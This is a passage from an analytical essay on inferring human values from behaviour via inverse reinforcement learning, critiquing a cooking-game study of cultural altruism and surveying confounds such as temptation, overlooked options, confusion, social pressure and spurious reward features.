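with the rewards first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. According to the 2023 version, the ratio was 0.43 for the reward learned from never sharing, 0.45 for the White group's, 0.65 for the Latino group's and 0.78 for the one learned from always sharing.

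The order matches how the groups behaved, so the method picked up the difference between them. The size of the ratio is harder to interpret. Any ratio below 1 means that taking an onion to the pot earns more per step than taking it to the bridge, yet the ratio is only 0.78 for a reward learned from a chef who shares every onion. Oliveira and colleagues explain that the two kinds of trip have features in common, such as holding an onion, which keeps the ratio away from 0 and 1. But the ratio still doesn't show how often an agent would share, because an agent maximises its total reward and the average per step ignores how long each trip takes. The University of Washington says in a statement that the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions when it played the game. The article supports this with sharing ratios and sample runs, but it doesn't report how many onions each agent gave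 away.

Oliveira and colleagues also report the values of three features, scaled so that having onions in one's own pot is worth 1.

| Feature | White group | Latino group |
|---|---|---|
| Onions in own pot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion on the bridge | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Other chef has an onion | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The last row may not measure each group's concern for the other chef. The network contains no such weights, and the article does not explain how the researchers extracted these values. Moving credit between steps, as potential shaping does, might also change the value of "onion on the bridge" without changing the fit. With only one reward per group and no margins of error, it is unclear how much 0.08 and 0.27 would change if the researchers retrained the networks or recruited other people.

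### Six new kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues then applied the two rewards, without further training, to six new layouts in which helping took more or less effort. The ratios below come from the 2023 version.

| Layout | Steps to help, compared with cooking | White group's ratio | Latino group's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fewer | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Fewer | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Fewer | 0.46 | 0.67 |
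| 3 | Fewer | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | More | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 5 | About the same | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 6 | More | 0.40 | 0.81 |

The Latino group's ratio is higher in every layout, and most of the ratios fall when helping is no longer the shorter trip. In layout 6, however, the Latino group's ratio reaches 0.81 even though helping takes more steps than cooking. This is higher than the ratio for always sharing in the original kitchen. No people played in the new layouts, so the results show that the difference between the two rewards persists, but not that either reward predicts what its group would do.

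### Keep or donate

A second test differed more from the cooking game. In the "Keep or Donate" task, an agent and a poorer neighbour each have some money. At every step both pay expenses of 1 unit, or 2 units with probability 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the neighbour receives 2. On average, the agent receives about 1.25 units per step and the neighbour 0.25, while each spends 1.2. At each step the agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit.

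The agent earned a reward of 1 whenever it had money and a further reward whenever the neighbour had money. This second reward was 0.08 for the "White" agent and 0.27 for the "Latino" agent, the values in the last row of the feature table. It was 0 for a non-altruistic reference agent and 1 for a fully altruistic one. After 100,000 practice episodes, the "Latino" agent donated more often than the "White" agent. This remained true when the researchers made the episodes longer or changed the odds of the larger expense.

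Oliveira and colleagues say that they linked the onion reward to the money task by hand, turning "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" into "I have the resource". They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. Other choices would have been reasonable. "Agent has onion" was among the 18 features and seems closer to "I have the resource" than "onions in pot" does. "Onion on the bridge", the feature closest to the act of giving, has no counterpart in the new task. Holding an onion also lasts only a few seconds, whereas money can stay in an account for many steps and earn the reward at each one, so a value of 0.27 need not mean the same thing in both tasks.

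These choices made the direction of the result almost certain. If two agents plan optimally and differ only in how much they value the neighbour having money, the one that values it more can't secure less money for the neighbour on average, because then at least one of the agents would do better by adopting the other's policy. Donating more is the obvious way to secure more. Any two numbers in the same order would have produced much the same contrast, even if they had nothing to do with onions or culture. The task shows that a value for another agent's resources can guide behaviour in a new problem, but it doesn't test whether 0.08 and 0.27 are the right values for the people who played the game.

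### What the traces leave out

The bot can pick up an onion only after the participant has put it on the bridge, and by then the trace has ended, so no trace shows the bot receiving the onion that the participant is carrying. Any onion the bot has during a trace came from its own store or from an earlier gift. The value of 0.27 may arise partly because people who share repeatedly more often have a partner with an onion.

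The traces also leave out what a participant loses by giving an onion away, because the lost time and any drop in soups delivered come later in the round. They show where each onion went, and the network has to account for this using the features available up to and including the moment the onion was dropped. Cutting the data this way simplifies the problem, but it removes both the benefit to the partner and the loss to the giver, which are what make an act altruistic.

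### Other reasons to share

A difference in skill could also produce a difference in sharing. Under Boltzmann choice, a player who prefers to cook gives away more onions if they choose less reliably. If we treat each group as a single cook and use the averages per soup, the Latino group would need to choose only about 18 per cent less reliably than the White group to produce the whole gap, even if both groups valued the same things. The measure also depends on skill. A player who shares one onion scores 0.5 if they deliver two soups but 0.25 if they deliver four.

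The groups also differed in gender and politics.

| | White group | Latino group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 22% | 48% |
| Left | 43% | 55% |
| Centre | 41% | 21% |
| Right | 16% | 25% |

In their supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared "about 10%" more than women in Round 1, an effect twice the size of the one between the cultural groups. It isn't clear whether this means 10 per cent or 0.1 onions per soup. If men shared 0.1 onions per soup more than women, the groups' different mixes of men and women would account for about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap between them. If men shared 0.2 more, double the raw gap, the mix would account for about 0.05. The Latino participants still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for age, gender and politics, so gender is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the networks learned from data that wasn't adjusted for gender,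 so the values of 0.08 and 0.27 include any effect of the gender mix.

The direction of the gender effect is another reason to be careful about calling the shared onions a measure of altruism. In *Gender differences in dictator giving* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), women gave about 40 per cent more than men when asked to divide money with someone else. Sharing in the cooking game may depend partly on something other than altruism, such as how comfortable people are with video games.

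Political orientation is less of a problem for the inferred rewards because the networks learned only from Round 1, before anyone had received help. The supplement links political orientation to how people responded to being helped. Among those helped in Round 2, left-leaning participants shared more in Round 3 than centrists did.

Sharing also required little sacrifice. Everyone received 2 dollars for about 10 minutes, however many soups they delivered, so giving away an onion lost them points but no money. In the original kitchen, the bridge was also closer than the pot. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, average donations fell when researchers introduced real stakes of up to a dollar. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of performance-based pay may have exaggerated the difference between their groups. It also affects what the values mean, because the scale sets the value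 of an onion in one's own pot to 1. A group that cares less about points will therefore appear to care more about the other chef, even if both groups care about the other chef equally.

The call for help may have given some participants another motive to share, either politeness or a wish to stop the bot from asking. The bot called only when it was empty-handed, so its requests always coincided with its need, and no participant played on the left beside a silent bot. The call was also not among the network's 18 inputs, so if people were responding to it, the network could only attribute their behaviour to other features.

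Reciprocity is a broader problem because the network's inputs include nothing from earlier rounds. The kitchen was the same in Rounds 1 and 3, so a reward learned from Round 1 predicts the same amount of sharing in both. But people who had received help shared about twice as much in Round 3. Either their values changed within minutes, or their sharing depended on how others had treated them. In both cases, 0.27 describes how a group behaved in its first minute of play and shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of that group.

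### What reanalysis could settle

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They note that they studied only two groups and one kind of altruism, designed the features for this particular game, and did not ask participants what they believed about the other player. They present the work as a proof of concept for learning "a limited type of altruistic behavior in an online game setting". *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), a statement from San Diego State University, where one author works, adds that the study does not claim that AI can fully replicate human moral reasoning. The results support the claim that IRL can turn a difference in how two groups play into a difference between two reward functions, but not yet the stronger claim that those functions contain each group's cultural values. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that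 he expects the approach to scale with larger and more varied datasets from each culture. But more data of the same kind would not rule out most of the alternative explanations.

The code and data are public, so other researchers could resolve some of the doubts without recruiting more participants. They could retrain the networks on many random samples of the participants to see how much 0.08 and 0.27 vary, and match the groups by gender, politics and number of soups delivered to see how much of the difference remains. They could also extend each trace until the bot picks up the onion, add the call for help to the inputs, and check whether the 16 per cent of onions in the traces agrees with the averages per soup. Replacing the network with a weighted sum would let them use the curvature test of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour to find out which of the 18 weights can be determined in this kitchen.

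Researchers would need new participants to learn how people behave when each soup earns money, when the bot stays silent, or when they know that their partner is a bot. Reanalysis can't show this because no participant experienced those conditions. Separating concern for the partner from a liking for passing onions would also require partners who want different things, as in the regrouping that Villin and Dimitrakakis use.

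Oliveira and colleagues propose the most direct test of transfer, which is to have Latino and White participants play the donation game. If the people don't differ as the agents did, they write, the AI is "culturally misaligned". They also give a reason why one game may not be enough. In an earlier study, Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game about trust differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

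## Causes of choice that can be mistaken for values

Suppose that in kitchens A and B the partner asks aloud for every onion, and that the cook doesn't care about the partner but finds it hard to turn down a request. Granting any request is worth 1.39 to the cook, and the cook's own costs have a weight of 2.77. In kitchen A, where a gift costs 1, keeping the onion is better by about 1.39, and the cook shares 20 per cent of the onions. In kitchen B, where a gift costs 0.5, the value of granting the request and the weighted cost cancel out, and the cook shares half. The observer earlier inferred from these same rates that the cook put a weight of 1.39 on the partner's benefit.

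The pull to answer requests is a *confound*, which means a cause of the recorded choices, other than the value of interest, that would produce the same record. More exactly, let $f(R,c)$ be the policy of a demonstrator with reward $R$, where $c$ stands for all the other causes of choice. The observer assumes some setting $c_0$ for these causes, such as "no reaction to requests". If the true setting is $c$, it confounds the estimate of a weight when some other reward $R'$, with a different value for that weight, satisfies

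$$f(R', c_0) = f(R, c).$$

Random noise can make a preference look weaker than it is but, unlike a confound, can't reverse it. If a cook who would otherwise share 20 per cent of the onions tosses a coin for one onion in ten, the rate rises to 23 per cent, and the inferred reward difference shrinks from −1.39 to −1.21. Tossing the coin more often moves the difference closer to zero, but never past it.

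A confound arises when the behavioural model leaves out a cause of the cook's choices. More records from the same kitchen won't reveal the confound, but the observer can often detect it by changing the suspected cause and keeping everything else the same. Potential shaping and the missing unit are a separate problem, because they remain even when the model includes every cause.

### False beliefs and temptation

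*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Their model of temptation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at a delay of $d$ steps counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so a person's preference can reverse as a reward gets close. Suppose a donut is worth 6 on arrival, while lunch at a vegetarian cafe is worth 2 on arrival and another 10 one step later. With $k=1$, someone who is 6 steps from the donut shop and 8 steps from the cafe values the donut at 6/7, or 0.86, and the cafe at 2/9 + 10/10, or 1.22. They set off for the cafe, but the route passes the donut shop. When they are one step from its door, the donut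 is worth 6/2 = 3 and the cafe, now 3 steps away, is worth 2/4 + 10/5 = 2.5, so they go into the donut shop instead.

Evans and colleagues call this person *naive* because they didn't foresee changing their mind. A *sophisticated* person does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. An observer who assumes ordinary noisy choice has to attribute the detour to error or a liking for walks.

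Evans and colleagues built an algorithm that uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting together. In one test, the same agent ate donuts in two episodes and took the long route to the cafe in a third. From these three episodes, the algorithm calculated a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise.

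When 50 people judged the same three episodes, 54 per cent said the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the algorithm, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. In a more convincing experiment, they showed 120 people an agent who had previously gone to the cafe, and these people rated temptation as the best explanation for both the lapse and the detour. The agents were only paths on a map, so there was no true preference to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues say future work needs a better standard than other people's judgement.

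A false belief could also explain the detour. Suppose the longer route passes a noodle shop that is closed. The person may have set out for noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. When participants didn't know what the agent knew, they favoured explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences over ones based on temptation, and so did the algorithm.

An observer can test for a false belief by correcting it. If the person knows that the noodle shop is closed and still takes the long route, noodles weren't the reason. To test for temptation, the observer can ask the person to choose in advance, when neither meal is close. Someone who orders the cafe's lunch the evening before, but buys a donut whenever they walk past the donut shop, has two conflicting preferences, and a record of lunches shows only one.

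### Options the person did not have or notice

A choice is evidence of a preference only relative to the options the person considered and rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) opens with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

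This kind of mistake can reverse the sign of an inferred preference. Suppose a trolley in the simpler kitchen blocks the way to the partner for three onions out of every four. When the way is clear, the cook gives the onion to the partner 80 per cent of the time, so the partner receives 20 onions out of every 100. An observer who thinks the way was always clear infers that giving is worth 1.39 less than keeping, when it is actually worth 1.39 more.

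Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulations where a person shows a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava. In one grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, as real people might if they took "goal" to mean "end". The person therefore overlooked a route that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal, and walked through lava instead. The robot assumed that the person had rejected the safe route, and it earned 0.666 less true reward than a robot that knew which routes the person had considered. For comparison, reaching the goal was worth 2 in the other grids.

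Most of the randomly generated mistakes did less harm, and the median loss was zero for every type. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few. Flashy packaging doesn't meet these conditions, because it makes shoppers overlook options they might have preferred, so the robot always errs by assuming too many. The worst losses occurred when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to the person, who also had options the robot didn't know about. The person's choice could then look like the worst one available, so the robot learned the opposite of the true reward.

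If the person picks an option that the observer thought was impossible, the observer's mistake is obvious. But the record of choices doesn't show when the observer wrongly assumes that the person had or noticed an option. To detect that mistake, the observer has to change the situation, for example by moving the trolley or pointing out the cheaper peanuts, and see whether the choice changes.

### Skill, effort and habit

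A lack of skill can make a caring person look selfish. Suppose the cook works slowly, so each gift costs 2 in kitchen A and 1 in kitchen B, twice what the observer assumes. Suppose the cook also gives the partner's benefit and their own costs the same weight, 1.39. Giving is then worth −1.39 in kitchen A and 0 in kitchen B, so the cook again shares 20 per cent of the onions in A and 50 per cent in B. The observer wrongly concludes that the cook cares half as much about the partner as about themselves. The observer could find the true cost by timing the cook with and without a gift to make.

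Small amounts of effort can also affect how generous people appear. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) used a *public-goods game*, in which four players each have 20 units of money and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows and is then split equally. Each unit contributed makes the group richer but returns less than one unit to its contributor, so players who want the most money for themselves should contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

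In one experiment, players filled in a form that asked how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. For 64 players, the form already had a 0 in every box, and for another 64 it had a 20. Anyone could change the entries for free. The first group contributed 6.5 units on average and the second 8.7. The difference could come from the effort of retyping 21 numbers or from players taking the pre-filled numbers as a hint, but an observer who didn't know about the forms might attribute it to generosity. A form that let players change every entry with one keystroke would help to separate the effect of effort from the effect of the hint.

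Habit makes people repeat an action because they did it last time. The standard behavioural models treat choices in the same state as independent, so a cook who shares 20 per cent of the onions should still share 20 per cent straight after a gift. If the rate after a gift is 60 per cent, something is carrying over from one choice to the next. It could be habit, the partner's thanks or the cook's mood. To test for habit, the observer would need to interrupt the routine, for example by having the cook start from a different place, and see whether the runs of gifts disappear.

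Learning algorithms can also learn a habit that the person doesn't have. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies imitation learners that see what the expert has just done. The expert's previous action often predicts the next one so well that the learner repeats it without learning the expert's reasons for either.

### Confusion that looks like kindness

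In the public-goods experiment, the players filled in the form twice, once for a game with three other people and once for a game with three computers that would contribute at random. They knew that nobody else would gain from what they gave in the game with computers. Of the 845 players, 76 per cent gave more when the other people gave more, which researchers usually interpret as a concern for fairness. But 69 per cent did the same with the computers. Average contributions were 6.8 units with people and 6.0 with computers. Only 7 per cent matched the contributions of people and gave nothing to computers, as someone who understood the game and cared about fairness would do.

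Economists have long suspected that some apparent generosity in public-goods games is confusion. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to measure how much. Players received 60 tokens in each of ten rounds and played in groups of five that changed every round. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to every member of the group if the player contributed it. One set of players earned what they made in the game. A second set was paid the same way but also learned how their earnings ranked within the group. A third set was paid only for their rank, from 95 cents for the highest earner to 65 cents for the lowest.

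| What players received | Average share of tokens contributed | Choices to contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Their earnings | 44% | 28% |
| Their earnings, with ranks shown | 23% | 43% |
| A payment for their rank | 13% | 75% |

Contributing nothing earns a player the most money in all three versions. When pay depends on rank, cooperating also can't make the group richer, because one player's gain is another's loss. Andreoni therefore attributed the contributions that remained in that version to confusion, and the extra contributions in the second version to kindness. By this measure, about 43 per cent of the decisions to contribute in the ordinary game came from kindness and 33 per cent from confusion. The rest disappeared when players saw their ranks, and could have come from either. Confusion accounted for 81 per cent of the decisions to contribute in the first round but only 14 per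 cent in the last, so an observer who recorded only the first round would see mostly mistakes.

Andreoni acknowledged that payment by rank could confuse people, in which case his figure for confusion is too high. He also suggested that contributions fall over time because kind players become frustrated, rather than because confused players learn. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested this by controlling what 616 players saw between rounds. Players who saw only what the others had contributed could become frustrated with them, but contributions fell faster, by 1.7 percentage points per round, among players who saw only their own earnings. This suggests that learning explains much of the decline.

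Researchers disagree about how much of the cooperation in public-goods games is due to confusion. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people fall into the same types of player with computers as with humans, and that those who misunderstand the game cooperate more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, responded by training their players more thoroughly. The trained players gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of types differed between the two games. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* also supports the view that confusion matters less. In that experiment, explaining to some players which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group had no statistically significant effect on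 what they contributed.

The training may not have worked as well as Wang and colleagues believed. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (*Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, 2024) point out that 74 per cent of the trained players in one of the two experiments still gave a wrong answer when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. Fosgaard and Wengström (*Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, 2024) add that the experiment had no comparison group with less training, so it can't show what the training achieved.

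Both sides find that people give money to computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that these players are following a social norm, and Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept that an instinct to cooperate might be triggered by mistake. An observer who wants to know whether the players care about others doesn't have to settle this, because neither a norm nor a misunderstanding of this kind depends on anyone benefiting. The observer needs to measure how much more people give when someone does benefit. In the experiment with 845 players, that was 0.8 units out of 6.8, or about 12 per cent, much less than Andreoni's 43 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because competing for rank discourages people from following a norm of cooperation, while playing with computers doesn't. Andreoni's method would then count norm-following as kindness, unlike the comparison with computers.

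### Social pressure and being observed

People may also fully understand a game and give because they feel they have to. In a *dictator game*, one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both players 5 dollars and the dictator another 5 dollars to share or keep. In other versions, the dictator could also take money from the other player.

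| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something | Average transfer to the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, after both players had worked for their money | 6% | −$1.00 |

If dictators gave money because they valued the other player having it, the option to take a dollar should have made little difference to them. Someone who would rather give a dollar than nothing has no reason to switch to giving nothing because a worse option has appeared. List suggests that the options change what a decent person is expected to do. Giving nothing looks selfish when it is the meanest choice, but it looks like restraint when the dictator could have taken money. He acknowledges that the experiment can't establish the exact mechanism. It also doesn't show that people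 are purely selfish, since 66 per cent of the dictators who had worked for their money neither gave nor took anything.

Letting people avoid knowing what their choice does also relieves the pressure. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had dictators choose between 5 dollars each and 6 dollars for themselves with 1 dollar for the other player. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on that experiment, report that 74 per cent chose the equal split. In a second version, the dictator's own payoffs were the same, but a coin toss had decided whether the selfish option would leave the other player with 1 dollar or 5. Dictators could click a button to find out which, but about half didn't. When the selfish option did leave the other player with 1 dollar, only 37 per cent of dictators chose the equal split.

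An observer who used the log-odds formula would infer that the equal split was worth 1.05 more than the selfish option in the first version and 0.53 less in the second. But anyone who wanted the equal outcome in the second version could still get it with one click. Some dictators apparently wanted it, because three quarters of those who looked and found a conflict chose the equal split. Others were fair only when they couldn't avoid knowing that the alternative was unfair.

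Larson and Capra checked whether the effort of clicking, or the presence of the experimenters, could explain these results. In their version, dictators opened one of two folders, so looking and not looking took the same effort, and not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. The share of equal splits still fell from 78 to 22 per cent. With only 27 dictators, these percentages are rough. But 78 per cent is close to the original 74, which suggests people don't need an experimenter watching to choose fairly when the consequences are plain. They may still care about how they look to the other player, or to themselves.

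The equivalent test in the kitchen adds a shutter that the cook can open to see whether the partner needs an onion. A cook who cares about the partner has a reason to open it, while one who shares only to avoid seeming mean has a reason to leave it closed.

### Features that accompany the valued thing

The confounds so far all affect the person's choices. Even without them, a learning algorithm can pick the wrong cause when something the person doesn't value happens to accompany what they do value. In the cooking-game study, for instance, the bot's call for help always coincided with its need for help.

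In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how much damage this can do even when the learned reward appears accurate. They wrote true rewards for three simulated robot tasks and used them to pick the better attempt in each of about 52,000 pairs of recorded attempts. They then trained a neural network to learn a reward from these comparisons, and trained a robot on the learned reward.

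| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front. Moving the spoon backwards through the scene therefore usually brought it closer to the mouth, and the network rewarded the backwards movement. A robot trained on this reward continued past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward scored this behaviour higher than that of a robot trained on the true reward, so the failure was in the reward, not the robot's training.

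Tien and colleagues' network failed even though it had every feature it needed, partly because it also had features it didn't need. In the reaching task, the learned reward depended on the speed of the robot's joints, which was irrelevant to the true reward, and the robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved sharply when they removed the irrelevant features. They also found that the problem can get worse when a feature that matters is missing from the network's input. Suppose the cook shares only when the head chef is in the room, and the head chef tends to come in when the partner's pot is boiling. If the record includes the pot but not the head chef, an algorithm will infer that the cook cares about the pot.

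Researchers first studied this problem closely in imitation learning, under the name *causal confusion*. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan and colleagues (2019) found that it arises naturally there, and that giving the learner more information can make its behaviour worse. They proposed training a policy that can run on any subset of the features, then trying different subsets in the real environment to find one that works. They tested this only in simplified settings where they had added the misleading feature themselves.

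In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervene more simply, by changing the state in which the expert starts. This helps reveal which features have no influence on the expert's actions, so the learner can ignore them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a feature that influences the expert. An observer of the cook could likewise start some shifts with the partner's pot boiling and the head chef at home.

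These remedies do not provide a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including driving systems that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robots that follow the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Nearly every case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The general alternative is to keep asking the expert what to do while the machine is running, which is expensive.

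### An onion nobody can use

In kitchens A and B, the observer can't separate the cook's two possible motives, concern for the partner and the pull to answer requests, because every onion there is both useful and requested. The observer needs a case in which an onion is useful or requested, but not both. Suppose the partner's stove has broken down for the night. The partner keeps asking for onions out of routine, the cook knows that they are useless, and sharing still carries a penalty of 1. A cook who cares about the partner now has nothing to gain from giving, which is worth −2.77, and shares about 6 per cent of the onions. A cook who feels a pull to answer requests feels it as strongly as before and shares 20 per cent.

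Fifty choices would usually be enough to tell these cooks apart. If the cook gives away 10 of 50 onions, that result is about 300 times as likely if the pull caused the choices as it is if concern for the partner did.

Sharing between 6 and 20 per cent of the useless onions would suggest a mixture of motives. Kitchens A and B fixed only the sum of the two weights, 1.39, but the broken stove gives a second equation that separates them. If the cook shares 12 per cent of the useless onions, the weight on the pull is 0.78 and the weight on the partner's benefit is the remaining 0.61.

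A high rate of sharing useless onions doesn't prove that the requests cause the sharing, because a cook with a habit of handing things over would do the same. The observer can check for this by also watching a night when the onions are useful but the partner stays silent. The table assumes that each gift lowers the cook's reward by 1 and that the cook has only one motive for sharing.

| | Concern for the partner | Pull to answer requests | Habit of handing things over |
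|---|---|---|---|
| Useful onion, partner asks | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Useless onion, partner asks | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Useful onion, partner silent | 20% | 6% | 20% |

The test can go wrong if the cook doesn't realise that the stove is broken. A caring cook will then also share 20 per cent of the onions, and the observer will wrongly conclude that the cook doesn't care. The test can also go wrong if the partner asks less insistently because the onions no longer matter. A cook who responds only to requests may then look caring.

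### When the cause is itself a value

A cook who answers every request may believe that coworkers owe each other an answer. If so, it would be odd to call the pull to answer a source of error, and a machine acting for the cook should presumably answer requests too. On this view, a reward function should include everything that moves a person.

The definition of a confound partly allows for this, since it refers to a value of interest. The pull and the cook's concern for the partner each confound an estimate of the other. But even if both are values, a machine that mistakes one for the other will do the wrong thing. If it infers that the cook cares about the partner, it will ignore requests for useless onions and bring useful ones that nobody asked for, and a cook who believes in answering requests would not want it to do either.

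The objection is also much weaker for some causes than for others. Nobody values the false belief that a noodle shop is open, and someone who learns the truth will change course without feeling they have given anything up. The same is true of peanuts a shopper didn't notice and rules a player misread. Temptation is harder to classify. Evans and colleagues treat a person's rewards before discounting as their real preferences, so they side with the person who sets out for the cafe over the same person at the door of the donut shop. A smoker who wants to quit would agree with that choice, but someone whose plans are needlessly strict might be better off with the donut.

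A person's choices provide some evidence about which of their motives they endorse. Someone who walks further to avoid a donut shop is treating the craving as something to escape. Similarly, if a cook who feels an urge to grant requests would give up an onion for an hour without any, the urge may be more of a burden than a principle. This isn't conclusive, because the cook might believe in granting requests and still prefer not to receive them, just as people who believe in paying their debts may prefer not to borrow. To find out whether the cook endorses the urge, the observer would have to ask, and the answer would be a self-report rather than evidence from choices.

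## The assumed link between values and choices

In the simpler kitchen, the cook gave away 20 onions in 100, and three different assumptions about how the cook chooses fit that record equally well. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with a rationality parameter of 1 concludes that giving is worth 1.39 less than keeping. A second observer, who thinks the cook tends to pick the worse action, uses a parameter of −1 and concludes that giving is worth 1.39 more than keeping. A third thinks the cook gives away a fifth of the onions at random, whatever giving is worth, and so learns nothing about the reward.

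Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a record of someone's choices can't justify dismissing the idea of a cook who loves giving but keeps failing to do it, though most people would dismiss it. They argued that this holds even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

### Planners and rewards

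Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour with whatever skill, bias and error the person has. A behavioural model is an observer's assumption about the planner. They set statistical problems aside by supposing the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Their argument has four premises.

1. Behaviour depends on the planner and the reward together.
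2. For any reward, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour.
3. The simplest pairs that fit include absurd ones, and reversing the reward in the intended pair makes it hardly more complicated.
4. The intended pair is more complicated than the simplest ones.

They conclude that an observer needs some further assumption, which can't come from watching the person.

Behaviour depends on both the planner and the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work, or may enjoy writing through the night. A machine that inferred the second explanation might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

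Every reward function fits the observed behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. In the original kitchen, the cook gives to an empty-handed partner and otherwise keeps, so a planner that always follows this rule fits the cook's choices when paired with any reward.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the policy with the highest return | The original rewards |
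| Finds the policy with the lowest return | The original rewards with their signs reversed |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the cook does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and follows the cook's rule | Any reward at all |

Observing choices in more kitchens won't help, because a planner that seeks the lowest return can do so in every kitchen. This problem is therefore worse than the experimental ambiguity Amin and Singh described, which an observer can remove by choosing the right environments.

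Knowing nothing about the planner would also expose a machine to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. The observer can't rule that reward out, because every reward fits the record of choices.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

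When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce the pair whose planner ignores the reward, or the pair that rewards the cook for doing whatever the cook does. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be. The reversed pair is about as simple as the intended one, because it differs only by two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward.

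One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single character and every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. That seems fair, because designing a language around the intended pair requires already knowing which pair is intended.

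Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Counting a program's running time doesn't penalise a planner that ignores the reward, since ignoring it takes no time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes pairs that put all the complexity on one side, but an absurd pair can still meet this requirement by putting the complexity in the planner for half the situations and in the reward for the other half.

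The claim that the intended pair is more complicated than the absurd ones has the weakest support. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and defend it informally. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. This disagreement may show there are several reasonable pairs rather than one very complicated one.

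But the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on this premise. Even if the intended pair were among the simplest, it would be nearly equal in simplicity to its reverse, and the observer would still need to assume that people generally pursue what they value.

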